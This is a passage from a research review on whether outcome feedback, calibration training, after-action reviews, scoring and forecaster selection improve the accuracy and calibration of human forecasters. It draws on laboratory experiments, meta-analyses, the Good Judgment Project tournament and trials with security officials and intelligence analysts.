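Few studies of numerical forecasting can show whether outcome feedback works, because people who forecast the same series repeatedly see each outcome before making the next forecast. Niu and Harvey avoided this problem by using a new series for each forecast. In their first experiment, they analyzed answers from 87 people who forecast inflation for twenty unnamed countries. For each country, participants saw ten years of inflation figures, forecast the next year's figure, and said how likely it was that their forecast was within 20% of the true figure. After each of the first ten forecasts, one group saw the true figure next to its own forecast. The other group never saw the outcomes.

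In Niu and Harvey's experiment, people without feedback overestimated inflation by 0.38 percentage points on average, compared with 0.22 for people who got feedback. But the average size of the error was 0.88 points in both groups, because the forecasts of people who got feedback were more erratic. Niu and Harvey suggest that seeing the outcomes made inflation look more volatile and that people then tried to imitate this volatility in their forecasts. They add that feedback could still help an organization that averages many people's forecasts, because averaging cancels much of the scatter but not a bias that everyone shares.

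Both groups were badly overconfident. People who got feedback thought on average that a forecast had a 48% chance of being close enough, but only about 24% were. Their overconfidence was 24 points for both the first ten countries and the last ten, while without feedback it rose from 29 points to 38. So feedback seems to have kept overconfidence from growing with practice, but it did not reduce it below its starting level. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.29 with feedback and 0.35 without. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and saying 24% every time would have scored about 0.18. The feedback screen gave inflation figures but not a running count of how many forecasts had come close enough, which would have helped most.

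Niu and Harvey then varied the amount of feedback in an experiment whose final analysis included 388 people. Some participants saw results after every forecast, some after every second or fifth, and some never. People who got feedback twice reduced their bias about as much as those who got it ten times. Some people received a summary, for example that they had overestimated inflation by 0.52 points on average. They did no better than people who saw only the figures, and they were about five points more overconfident. Participants may also have learned something about that particular year, because inflation fell in 14 of the 20 countries. Niu and Harvey doubt this, since forecasts did not drift downward over the first ten countries.

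Earlier work reviewed by Niu and Harvey suggests that outcome feedback reduces bias in confidence mainly when the questions are similar. In a 1993 experiment by Winman and Juslin, people judged which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden. Those who learned whether each answer was right had lost their overconfidence by the fourth of six rounds, while the others stayed overconfident. Keren found no such effect in 1988 with unrelated general-knowledge questions. A likely reason is that people can more easily see that they overestimate their knowledge when their mistakes are all on one subject. A 1992 study by Zakay did find an effect with unrelated questions, but only when people answered on a computer, and each group had only ten people.

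Outcome feedback seems to help most when it surprises people. Stone and Opel describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who then learned the answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others were overconfident. But in a study by Stankov and Crawford, people who got outcome feedback on a vocabulary test became more overconfident, presumably because they felt they were doing better than they were. Stone and Opel conclude that outcome feedback reduces overconfidence to the extent that it gives people an accurate sense of how they are doing.

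Outcome feedback is an especially poor way to learn which evidence to rely on. In a common type of experiment, participants predict something like a student's exam result from several clues, such as past grades and absences. Niu and Harvey report that people generally don't learn from outcomes when there are more than two or three clues, and that outcome feedback can make their predictions worse in complex tasks. Todd and Hammond suggested in 1965 that this is because someone who learns that a predicted exam result was too high doesn't learn whether to give less weight to past grades or more weight to absences. Most forecasts in organizations involve many more than three clues, so a review that reports only what happened will probably do little to improve discrimination.

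### Why calibration feedback sometimes fails

The successes with calibration feedback involved small groups and close attention from researchers. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, wanted a method that could train large numbers of people without expert coaches. In two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, participants chose the more populous of two urban areas and stated their confidence, much as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants had done. One group learned whether each answer was right and saw its percentage of correct answers after each block of questions. Another group also got a score after every question and learned at the end of each block whether it was overconfident or underconfident overall. Neither group became better calibrated than a control group.

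The score came from the Practical scoring rule. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) argues that a rule for training people needs to do more than reward honest probabilities. The Practical rule modifies the logarithmic rule, which penalizes forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer. Under the plain logarithmic rule, someone who is 90% sure loses 0.11 points if right and 2.30 if wrong. The modified rule should be easier to understand, but the score for a single question still depends heavily on luck.

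People in this experiment did not improve, even though the questions all concerned one subject and the feedback told them which way their confidence was wrong. Those features alone therefore don't explain why feedback works. One remaining difference from Stone and Opel's experiment is personal attention. Their experimenter explained each student's graph, asked the student to repeat the advice, gave more training to the few who couldn't, and let every student keep the graph during the second test. Martin and Mandel observe that the methods known to work usually involve intensive sessions with experienced facilitators. If they are right, an organization that only emails its analysts a score each quarter should expect little improvement.

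The other possibility is that the earlier studies exaggerated the effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained 24 people and Stone and Opel gave calibration feedback to 29, whereas Martin and Mandel's experiments had 1,481 participants in total and were much less likely to miss a large effect. But several research groups found gains, and in Stone and Opel's experiment the gain on hard slides exceeded that of a control group, though the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). Most plausibly, calibration feedback works when someone makes sure that people understand and use it, but its typical benefit is smaller than the early studies suggested. Officials and analysts might also respond differently from students. Friedman tested this in a trial with security officials, and Kelly and Mandel in one with intelligence analysts.

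Martin and Mandel also measured actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view. People who scored higher on it were better calibrated overall, but they did not improve more across the blocks. An organization might therefore get better-calibrated forecasts by choosing forecasters with this habit, whether or not it gives them feedback.

### Whether the gains carry over and last

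After calibration feedback, people can lower all their probabilities without learning which ones were too high. Stone and Opel's students seem to have done this. Before feedback, they were overconfident by 19 points on the hard slides and 4 points on the easy ones. Feedback cut their overconfidence by 8 points on the hard slides and 6 on the easy ones, which left them still overconfident on the hard slides and slightly underconfident on the easy ones. After the training, they rarely used 0% or 100%, and most of their answers lay between 30% and 70%. Niu and Harvey saw a similar pattern with outcome feedback, which lowered overconfidence by about the same amount whether countries were easy or hard to forecast.

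A general reduction in confidence works only if the next questions are about as hard as the last. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran into this problem in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), when they tested whether their training had lasted. Sixteen of their 24 trainees returned, either three to six months after three training sessions or a year after eleven. One misread the instructions. The remaining 15 answered 500 questions about populations, distances and historical dates, as did 12 untrained people and 8 psychologists and research assistants who knew the literature on overconfidence.

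The effects of the training seemed to last. The trainees' average calibration error was 0.0055, less than half the untrained group's 0.0118. Untrained people said they were certain of 22% of their answers and got 85% of those right. Trainees said they were certain of 10% of their answers and got 96% of those right.

But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warned that the trainees might have been lucky with the difficulty of the test. The trainees answered 67% of the questions correctly, the same share as in their last round of training, so a level of confidence that had suited the training also suited the test. To check whether people adjusted to difficulty, the researchers split the questions into an easy half and a hard half, then divided the rise in average confidence from hard to easy questions by the rise in the share of correct answers. Someone who adjusts perfectly scores 1. The untrained group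 averaged 0.37 and the trainees 0.30, so training had not taught people to notice when a question was hard.

The experts did better on this measure, at 0.60, but all eight were underconfident. On average they were 68% confident and right 75% of the time, so their calibration was no better than that of untrained people. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, who were among the eight, thought the experts had been so determined not to be overconfident that they went too far. Staff who have heard many lectures on overconfidence may well overcorrect in the same way.

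Calibration training carries over only partly to other kinds of questions. In the original training study, trainees did modestly better on several related tasks and no better on two others. Lichtenstein later became more doubtful about such training. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed that people who get no outcome feedback should expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent, and concluded that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". Events that depend on the same election, for example, may all happen or all fail to happen, and either result can look like bad calibration even if the probabilities were sound.

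There is even less evidence on how long the benefits of outcome feedback last. In Winman and Juslin's experiment and both of Niu and Harvey's, the gains persisted after the feedback stopped, which suggests that people had learned something and were not just trying harder while someone checked their answers. However, Niu and Harvey tested this only on the next ten countries in the same sitting, and they say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

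The most encouraging result on carry-over comes from *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023). In the study, 153 business students made 52 forecasts of American football games over 11 weeks. Students who used a more challenging version of the training app, for less than 30 minutes, were modestly less overconfident and better calibrated in these forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the study exploratory, and because they compared matched students, differences in motivation that the matching missed could explain some of the gain. Still, the study is some evidence that brief practice without a coach can improve real forecasts weeks later, which would be hard to believe from Martin and Mandel's results alone.

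## Studies of after-action reviews

In after-action reviews, or debriefs, people discuss what they did, whereas the experiments in the last section mostly gave people scores. Researchers have tested these reviews in dozens of studies, mainly in military and medical training, and found that they usually improve performance by a worthwhile amount. But these studies measured how well people carried out tasks, such as reviving a newborn in a simulation. Neither of the two main summaries of this research lists forecast accuracy or calibration among its outcomes.

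### How a review runs

The U.S. Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from mistakes and successes, and many companies later adopted it, according to Wharton Executive Education's *After-Action Reviews* (2021). Most versions still center on the Army's four parts, which run from what was supposed to happen to what to do differently next time. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a 2021 research summary for child welfare agencies, describes a common sequence in which the leader explains the purpose and ground rules, the group works through the four parts, and someone sums up the main points. Some organizations also write a report with recommendations. Either an expert or the participants themselves can lead the discussion.

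Suppose a hospital team practices resuscitation on a mannequin. The team meant to start ventilation within one minute, but a video shows that it took two. In the discussion, two nurses realize that each thought the other was fetching the mask. The team agrees that the leader will assign one person to fetch it, and tries again that afternoon. The team has an objective record, a cause it can identify and a quick chance to test the remedy.

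### How much debriefs help

In a paper on retaining trained skills, Muñoz et al. (2022) cite two meta-analyses of debriefing. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples from 31 studies, with 2,136 individuals or teams, and found that those who debriefed did 0.67 standard deviations better on average than the comparison group (*d* = 0.67). Keiser and Arthur (2021) combined 61 studies and found a larger average effect (*d* = 0.79).

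A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If trainees on a simulator average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.67 raises the average to 76.7. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee who debriefed would beat about 75% of those who did not. With an effect of 0.79, that trainee would beat about 79%.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe their result as a 25% improvement, an often repeated figure. It appears to refer to a rise from the 50th percentile to the 75th, since their other percentages fit the same conversion. It doesn't mean that people did 25% more or made 25% fewer mistakes. In the simulator example, scores rise by less than 10%.

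The true effect is probably somewhat smaller than the average of 0.67. Three samples had very large effects, between 2.83 and 4.71, and without them the average falls to 0.54. The average effect was 1.07 in studies that relied on ratings by people and 0.58 in those with objective measures. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also found only two unpublished studies, and researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because the 17 samples with a separate control group showed about as much benefit as the 29 that compared people with their own earlier performance. However, many of the studies did not assign participants at random.

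### Which features matter

The table shows Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's results for different kinds of debrief, with and without the three extreme samples.

| Type of debrief | Samples | *d*, all samples | *d*, without the three extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team debrief, team performance measured | 10 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Team debrief, individual performance measured | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Individual debrief, aimed at the individual's performance | 19 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
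| Individual debrief, aimed at the team's performance | 2 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| With video or another electronic aid | 33 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Without such an aid | 6 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Simulated task | 40 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Real work | 6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Debriefs seem to work better when they match the level at which people perform, with teams discussing the team's work and individuals discussing their own. This advantage is much weaker without the extreme samples, two of which were team debriefs. The apparent threefold advantage of having a facilitator comes from a comparison with only two samples that lacked one, with 53 participants in total.

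Keiser and Arthur had more studies and reached some different conclusions. According to QIC-WD's summary, team reviews work better when the team leads itself, while individual reviews work better when an expert leads. Objective records such as videos or documents make reviews more effective overall, though they matter less when an expert is guiding one person. Reviews longer than 20 minutes help individuals more than teams. How closely the review follows a set structure seems to make no difference. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found little benefit from electronic aids, but that is a weaker test of objective records, since a debrief without video can still use written records.

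### What the studies measured

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli included only studies that measured performance, using simulator results, game scores, personnel and hospital records, or ratings. Of their 46 samples, 40 came from simulations and 28 from medicine, with some from both. Keiser and Arthur also covered attitudes, knowledge, and processes such as communication and teamwork. If either meta-analysis included studies that scored forecasts, it did not report them separately.

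The studies QIC-WD lists cover topics including soldiers' navigation missions, daily production by manufacturing teams, and students talking with patients about suicidal thoughts. The one closest to forecasting uses a business decision-making exercise. Good decisions can require forecasts, but better results in such an exercise don't show that the forecasts improved, because players may simply have learned the rules of the game.

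Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's definition of a debrief also excludes much of the feedback that forecasters get. A session counted only if it involved participants actively, aimed at improvement rather than judgment, concerned specific events and drew on more than one source of information. An email telling an analyst that her 90% forecasts came true 70% of the time would not involve her actively, and it would probably not concern specific events, since it describes a general pattern. The meta-analysis therefore offers no support for sending people their scores.

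### Feedback can make performance worse

Feedback in general has a less consistent record than debriefs. In 1996 the psychologists Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 results, based on 23,663 observations, in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it, which sampling error did not explain. If the effects followed a bell curve, a third of them falling below zero would imply a standard deviation of about 0.95, more than twice the average.

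In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi say that information about failure and information about success had similar effects on average, so the harm did not come only from bad news. They theorize that feedback shifts people's attention, sometimes toward the task and sometimes toward themselves. If they are right, the form of a forecasting score would matter. An analyst who learns that too few of her 90% forecasts come true can change what she calls 90%, but if she learns only that she ranks ninth out of ten, she may think mostly about her reputation.

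Later research on students also found a positive average effect, with widely varying results. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 435 studies of learning and found an average effect of 0.48 standard deviations. A review by the EPPI-Centre, a British research group, compared feedback with no feedback or usual practice and found an average effect of only 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.25), enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. According to the review, results varied so much that even this average may not be a useful guide.

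How employees respond to feedback at work may depend largely on whether they trust the person giving it. *Examining the relationship between supervisory feedback characteristics and employee feedback processing* (Zyberaj, 2026) combined 24 studies and found that the supervisor's credibility was among the traits most closely linked to how employees received feedback. The outcomes were reactions, such as accepting the feedback or intending to respond, and people can accept criticism without acting on it.

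Debriefs seem less likely than feedback in general to harm performance. Without the three extreme samples, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli estimate that the middle 80% of true effects lie between 0.35 and 0.73. One likely reason is that their definition of a debrief excludes performance appraisals and other sessions meant mainly to judge people. Forecast reviews used to decide bonuses would be much closer to appraisals.

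### Reviews after real emergencies

Emergency services hold reviews after disasters too, but the same problems keep appearing in their reports. *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2012) examined 91 reports from a national database, mostly by state and local health departments. Fifty-five concerned the 2009–2010 H1N1 flu pandemic, and 36 concerned hurricanes Katrina (2005), Gustav and Ike (both 2008).

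Agencies described similar difficulties in running their emergency operations centers during the pandemic and the hurricanes. Confusion over roles made up 26% of the problems reported in the pandemic and 18% of those in the hurricanes. Poor knowledge or use of the Incident Command System, the standard American way of organizing a response, made up 13% and 25%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

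Many reports gave no examples of what had gone wrong and did not look for underlying causes. Their recommendations were often too vague to act on. One agency wanted to "create a robust crisis emergency response communication plan" but did not say what the plan should contain. The mannequin exercise, by contrast, produced both an identified cause and a specific remedy.

Savoia and colleagues pooled reports from many agencies without following any one agency over time, so some may have learned from their own reviews. Agencies that fixed a problem would also have had no reason to report it again. But similar complaints go back much further. In *Lessons We Don't Learn*, Donahue and Tuohy (2006) quote official reports on Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina that all describe problems with command. Their review was informal,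 and large disasters may always strain the chain of command. Still, the eleven experienced incident managers they brought together readily named the same recurring problems.

The managers blamed several problems that training exercises mostly avoid. They said agencies leave important details out of reports because they fear punishment. Reports often arrive after politicians have lost interest and the money has gone. Staff put so much work into writing the report that they feel they have learned its lessons, and then don't practice them. The police response to school shootings was an exception. After the 1999 attack at Columbine High School, police tactical teams across the United States changed their procedures within 18 months. The managers credited public fear, the local police's willingness to admit error and the rapid distribution of a new protocol to every department.

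Some organizations leave many of their reviews unfinished. According to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had completed reviews for only 29% of disasters from 2017 through 2019. It also had no formal way to track whether anyone carried out the fixes. FEMA launched a tracking system in June 2022, and the auditors closed their recommendation. The system makes unfinished work visible, but doesn't by itself show whether FEMA now repeats fewer mistakes.

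### How far the results apply to forecasting

The trials show that people can improve by discussing their own recent work, especially when they will soon do something similar again. A warehouse team that predicts each day's deliveries could work this way, reviewing its misses every week and forecasting again right away. A ministry that forecasts migration five years ahead is more like the emergency services, because the next comparable case may come long after the review, and different staff may handle it.

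Debriefs could improve discrimination by showing why a forecaster lacked useful information. Suppose a company gives a product an 80% chance of launching by June, and it launches in September. In the debrief, the purchasing department says it knew in March about a supplier's delay but nobody asked. Calibration feedback could not have identified this problem. After the debrief, the company can require its forecasters to check with purchasing, which should help them tell which launches are at risk.

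The same debrief could also do harm. If 80% was the right forecast, about one launch in five will still be late, and a team that asks what went wrong will usually find something, partly because of hindsight bias. If the team then lowers its next 80% forecasts to 60%, but the events still happen 80% of the time, its expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.20 (lower is better). Trainees in a simulator face less of this risk because a two-minute delay in ventilating a baby is a mistake regardless of the outcome.

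Reviewing some forecasts that came true alongside those that failed would help, because a weakness equally common in both probably did not cause the failures. The team would also need its full calibration record to see whether its 80% forecasts fail too often. FEMA, for example, could use both to improve its spending estimates. Ashworth (2024) reports in *FEMA Objects To Studying COVID-19 Lessons Learned* that auditors urged the agency in 2024 to document lessons from COVID-19 so that it could better estimate what future catastrophes would cost its disaster fund, and that FEMA was reluctant. Comparing its estimates with actual spending would show how far off they were, and a debrief could help explain why.

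The effects of 0.67 and 0.79 make debriefs worth testing on forecasters, but they don't estimate how much an organization's forecast accuracy would improve, and no simple discount would turn them into an estimate. For such a test, the findings on debrief features suggest recording forecasts and the reasons for them in advance, reviewing joint forecasts with the team and individual forecasts with the individual, and keeping the results out of performance appraisals.

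## Field trials with officials, analysts and volunteer forecasters

Researchers have run trials with security officials, intelligence analysts and volunteers who forecast world events. None of these trials tested a debrief. They show that an hour or less of training improves accuracy modestly, often just by making people less certain, and that teamwork and picking good forecasters also help. The effect of regular scoring is harder to establish, because researchers who scored forecasters usually scored all of them.

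### A two-minute briefing for security officials

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 national security officials studying at four military colleges, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. They came from more than forty countries, and about three-quarters were serving officers. Each official put probabilities on 30 to 40 statements, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, for a total of 63,130 judgments.

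The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they called 90% likely were true about 57% of the time, and when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.25, which they would have got by answering 50% every time. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they had some knowledge, but their overconfidence outweighed it in their scores.

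Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read a briefing before the survey, which took about two minutes to read, while 643 others went straight to the questions. The briefing explained that earlier groups had been overconfident, showed a graph of their calibration, and pointed out that nearly all of them would have scored better with less certainty. The officials who read it had an average score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't (lower is better), an improvement of about 6%, or a quarter of a standard deviation.

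About 91% of the gain came from lower certainty. The average distance between an official's probabilities and 50% fell from 28 points to 23. Only 57% of the statements that officials called 90% likely were true. Saying 90% for all of those statements scores 0.35 on average, where lower is better, while saying 85% scores 0.32 and saying 57% scores 0.245. A five-point cut therefore helps but leaves most of the error from overconfidence. Even after the briefing, the average official did worse than someone who always said 50%.

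The officials read about other people's errors rather than their own, so the study did not test a feedback review. About 96% of the judgments concerned existing facts, and only about 2,500 were forecasts. Each official took only one survey, so how long the effect lasted is unknown. The focus on existing facts is probably the least serious of these limits, because the officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts, though those questions may have been harder. After the survey, Friedman also gave participants feedback on their own results, which is much closer to what a review would provide, but did not survey them again to measure its effect.

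One advantage of the briefing over a review is that an organization with few settled forecasts of its own can use the record of similar people immediately. But its staff may differ from those people. The Canadian intelligence unit that Mandel and Barnes studied was underconfident, so Friedman's briefing would probably have made its forecasts worse.

Friedman also found an error that an organization can check for without waiting for outcomes. Some officials estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others estimated the chance of the reverse. The two averages should total about 100%. Across 280 such questions, they totaled 110%, which suggests that people lean toward believing whatever statement they are asked about. The calibration figures show the same lean. Statements that officials called 90% likely were true 33 points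 less often than that, but those called 10% likely were true only 22 points more often.

### Training and teams in the Good Judgment Project

The longest trial of forecasting methods came from a tournament in the early 2010s. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for U.S. intelligence agencies, paid five university groups to compete at forecasting world events. After two years the Good Judgment Project, the group that included Tetlock, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock and three co-authors credit the win to training, teams and prediction markets, selecting the best forecasters, and algorithms for combining forecasts.

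The project used random assignment to test training and teamwork. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017), Moore, Swift and colleagues analyzed three years of results from 2,860 volunteers and 344 questions, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date. Volunteers could change their forecasts as often as they liked until a question closed.

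Some volunteers took an hour of online training before their first forecast. It taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, to use statistical models where they could, and to avoid overconfidence and excessive caution. They also took a short test, stated how sure they were of each answer, and learned how accurate they had been. Separately, the project assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to join online teams of about 15, whose members shared information and criticized one another's reasoning.

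In the table, a forecast counts as correct if the outcome that the forecaster thought likeliest happened.

| Group | Average confidence | Correct forecasts | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training helped mostly by lowering confidence, and teamwork mostly by making people right more often. Training reduced overconfidence about as much at the end of the nine-month forecasting year as at the start. This is much better evidence of a lasting effect than Friedman's single survey could provide, and it makes the modest gains Gruetzemacher and colleagues found weeks after app-based practice easier to believe.

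Less than an hour of training also improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training, according to *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), which covers four years of the tournament. If untrained forecasters averaged 0.20, for example, trained ones would have averaged between 0.178 and 0.188. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that both training and teamwork improved discrimination as well as calibration. Calibration feedback rarely improved discrimination in the laboratory. The training probably did because it taught people how to make a forecast, for example by looking up how often similar events happen, and not only how sure to be.

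The extra attention that trainees received probably doesn't explain the gain in calibration. In the first year the project gave some volunteers a different kind of training, which *Better forecasting* describes as thinking through assumptions, driving forces, and best and worst cases. Moore and colleagues report that this training had no effect on overconfidence. They can't say which parts of the successful training worked. It included a round of feedback on test questions, which may explain some of its effect, but the project never tested the feedback separately.

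### Whether regular scoring helped

During those three years, the project scored everyone. It calculated average Brier scores after the first ten questions closed, updated them each time another question closed, and ranked the volunteers on leaderboards. Because the project didn't withhold scores from a random group, the main experiment can't show how the scores affected accuracy.

Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that regular feedback mattered, but their own data give this little support. If volunteers had been learning from their scores, their calibration should have improved with experience. It was good from the start, and volunteers with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than those in their first year. However, the analysis leaves out the very best forecasters in the second and third years, because the project had moved them into separate teams. If some of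 them had become the best by learning from their scores, leaving them out would hide that improvement.

Scoring might also help even if forecasters learn nothing from their scores. People who know that somebody will check their forecasts may take more care from the first day, which would fit the volunteers' good early calibration. If so, an organization would gain from announcing that it keeps score, even if nobody studied the results. But the volunteers may simply have been careful people. When they said 80%, Friedman's officials were right 55% of the time and the project's forecasters about 75%. The forecasters had volunteered, could look things up and could change their minds, so the difference could easily have arisen without any scoring.

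Three years of Brier scores did not stop volunteers from expressing false certainty, even though a wrong forecast made with certainty gets the worst possible score. Volunteers said they were absolutely certain in about 8% of forecasts, but only 84% of those forecasts were right. When they said 95%, they were right 90% of the time. False certainty was most common soon after a question opened, when forecasters knew least.

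The project came closer to testing scoring itself in its fourth year, from August 2014 to June 2015. On a separate website, some volunteers received accuracy scores and others received no feedback of any kind. The project then averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages on 135 questions. The group with feedback scored 0.141 and the group without it scored 0.206. (The project used Brier's original scale, so these figures and those below are half the published ones.)

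A gap of 31% would be impressive if scoring were the only difference between the groups. But the researchers, who describe random assignment on this website, also caution that people did not enter the group without feedback at random. The scored group also received about 15 minutes of training. That probably matters little, because in another part of the same year's experiment the average forecast of a trained group scored 0.139 and that of an untrained group 0.135. Averaging many people's forecasts may already remove much of the error that training corrects. A more worrying possibility is that people who never hear how they are doing lose interest and stop updating their forecasts, in which case the gap would be real but would reflect effort rather than skill.

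### Judging people on results or on reasoning

An organization that scores forecasts also has to decide whether to hold people responsible for the scores. Many psychologists advise against it, arguing that people become anxious and defensive when they have to answer for results, but think more carefully when they have to answer for their reasoning. Results also depend partly on luck. Most of the experiments behind this advice lasted a single session and used tasks with known answers, which makes them a poor guide to forecasting.

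The Good Judgment Project studied this question over ten months with 1,850 volunteers. It gave them all 90 minutes of training, then randomly assigned each to one of three groups. It judged the first group on accuracy, the second on reasoning and the third on both equally. The reasoning score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it came from other forecasters' ratings of the volunteer's written explanations, and half from behavior that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and reading news stories.

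| Judged on | Regular feedback | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Solo forecasters who stayed | How often an explanation changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Brier scores and ranking | 0.139 | 86% | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and reasoning equally | Both kinds of score | 0.149 | 82% | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | Monthly reasoning scores | 0.165 | 78% | 10.6% |

The people judged on accuracy made the best forecasts as a group, and their lead over those judged on reasoning grew during the year. Individually, the two sets of people differed much less, by about 0.01 on the Brier score, and the difference disappeared when the researchers measured errors without squaring them. Individuals judged on both were about as accurate as those judged on accuracy alone.

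This is the best randomized evidence that people learn from regular scores. Volunteers judged on reasoning also learned how each question turned out, but they did not see a breakdown of their Brier scores until the season was over. The comparison is therefore partly between people who got accuracy scores all year and people who learned only the outcomes. If people learn from scores, the lead of those who got them all year should grow over time.

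The same lead could also have grown because volunteers judged on reasoning were working toward a different goal, and the hours they spent polishing explanations and collecting links may have left less time for their forecasts. More of them also dropped out. Volunteers judged on both reasoning and accuracy had the same reasons to polish their explanations but also received accuracy scores, and individually they forecast as well as those judged on accuracy alone. This is some evidence that the lead came from the accuracy scores or from knowing that accuracy counted, but the experiment can't separate the two.

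Forecasters judged on their reasoning wrote explanations that were more likely to persuade others to change their forecasts, and 85% of all such changes made the forecast more accurate. The average improvement per change was the same whichever group had written the explanation. An organization whose forecasters write for colleagues might therefore do best by judging them on both reasoning and accuracy.

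Volunteers with usernames on a leaderboard have much less to lose than an analyst whose promotion depends on a score. The type of task may matter as well. Many tasks in intelligence agencies and ministries are politically charged or involve a lot of chance. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a University of Pennsylvania dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports a series of experiments in which holding people accountable for their judgments on such tasks generally did not help and sometimes did harm.

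### Selecting good forecasters

Scores can improve an organization's forecasts even if no forecaster learns from them. Suppose two analysts split the work evenly and average 0.15 and 0.25, where lower is better, so the office averages 0.20. If the manager gives all the questions to the first analyst, the office's average falls to 0.15. Someone who looked only at the average might conclude that scoring had made the analysts better forecasters.

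Each year the Good Judgment Project put the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, together in elite teams. Mellers and colleagues (2015) call this practice tracking and describe it as the winning strategy in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*. People who top a ranking have usually been lucky as well as good, so their results tend to fall back toward the average the next time, which statisticians call regression toward the mean. The superforecasters' results did not fall back in either of the two years after their selection.

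The superforecasters had talent, but they also had unusually good teammates and a flattering title, all of which could have contributed to their lasting lead. The project chose them by score instead of at random. To separate these causes, it would have had to leave a random half of its top scorers in ordinary teams. Other evidence suggests that talent matters, though. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants and reports that their skill was surprisingly consistent over two years. Those who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness tended to forecast better.

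An organization can use scores in this way without moving anyone to another team. Atanasov (2020) cites an earlier finding that combined forecasts were more accurate when people with good past records were given more weight. This only works if there are enough forecasts to tell skill from luck, and the average volunteer in the project's first three years answered 65 questions.

### Feedback to working analysts and weather forecasters

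Two field studies gave professionals feedback on their own judgments, but neither had a control group. The first, *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024), tested a commercial calibration course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. One of the analysts' agencies had used the course before and asked for an evaluation.

The course consists of online videos and takes three to four hours. Analysts completed six sets of practice questions, and after each set they learned which answers were right and how their confidence compared with their results. They also learned techniques for checking their confidence. In one, an analyst who is 70% sure of an answer imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if her answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays the same amount 70% of the time. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than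 70% sure and should lower her estimate. In another, she assumes that her answer is wrong and tries to explain why.

Kelly and Mandel tested the analysts about a week before the course and again afterward, in most cases within five days. Each test had 20 true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger and 20 questions that asked for a range with a 90% chance of containing a city's population. The two kinds of question gave opposite results.

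The analysts were overconfident about their ranges. Across both tests, their 90% ranges contained the true figure only about 56% of the time. The course reduced this bias by more than one standard deviation. On the true-or-false statements, the analysts were underconfident from the start. Across both tests, they were about 66% sure on average and right 78% of the time. After the course they were even more underconfident, by about a third of a standard deviation. The analysts who improved most on one kind of question did not tend to improve on the other.

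Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident in general but no better at telling when they were right. They note that the course spends much more time on overconfidence than on underconfidence, and that imagining an answer is wrong, one of its exercises, can only lower confidence. The course would have looked excellent if they had tested the analysts only with range questions, and harmful if they had used only true-or-false statements.

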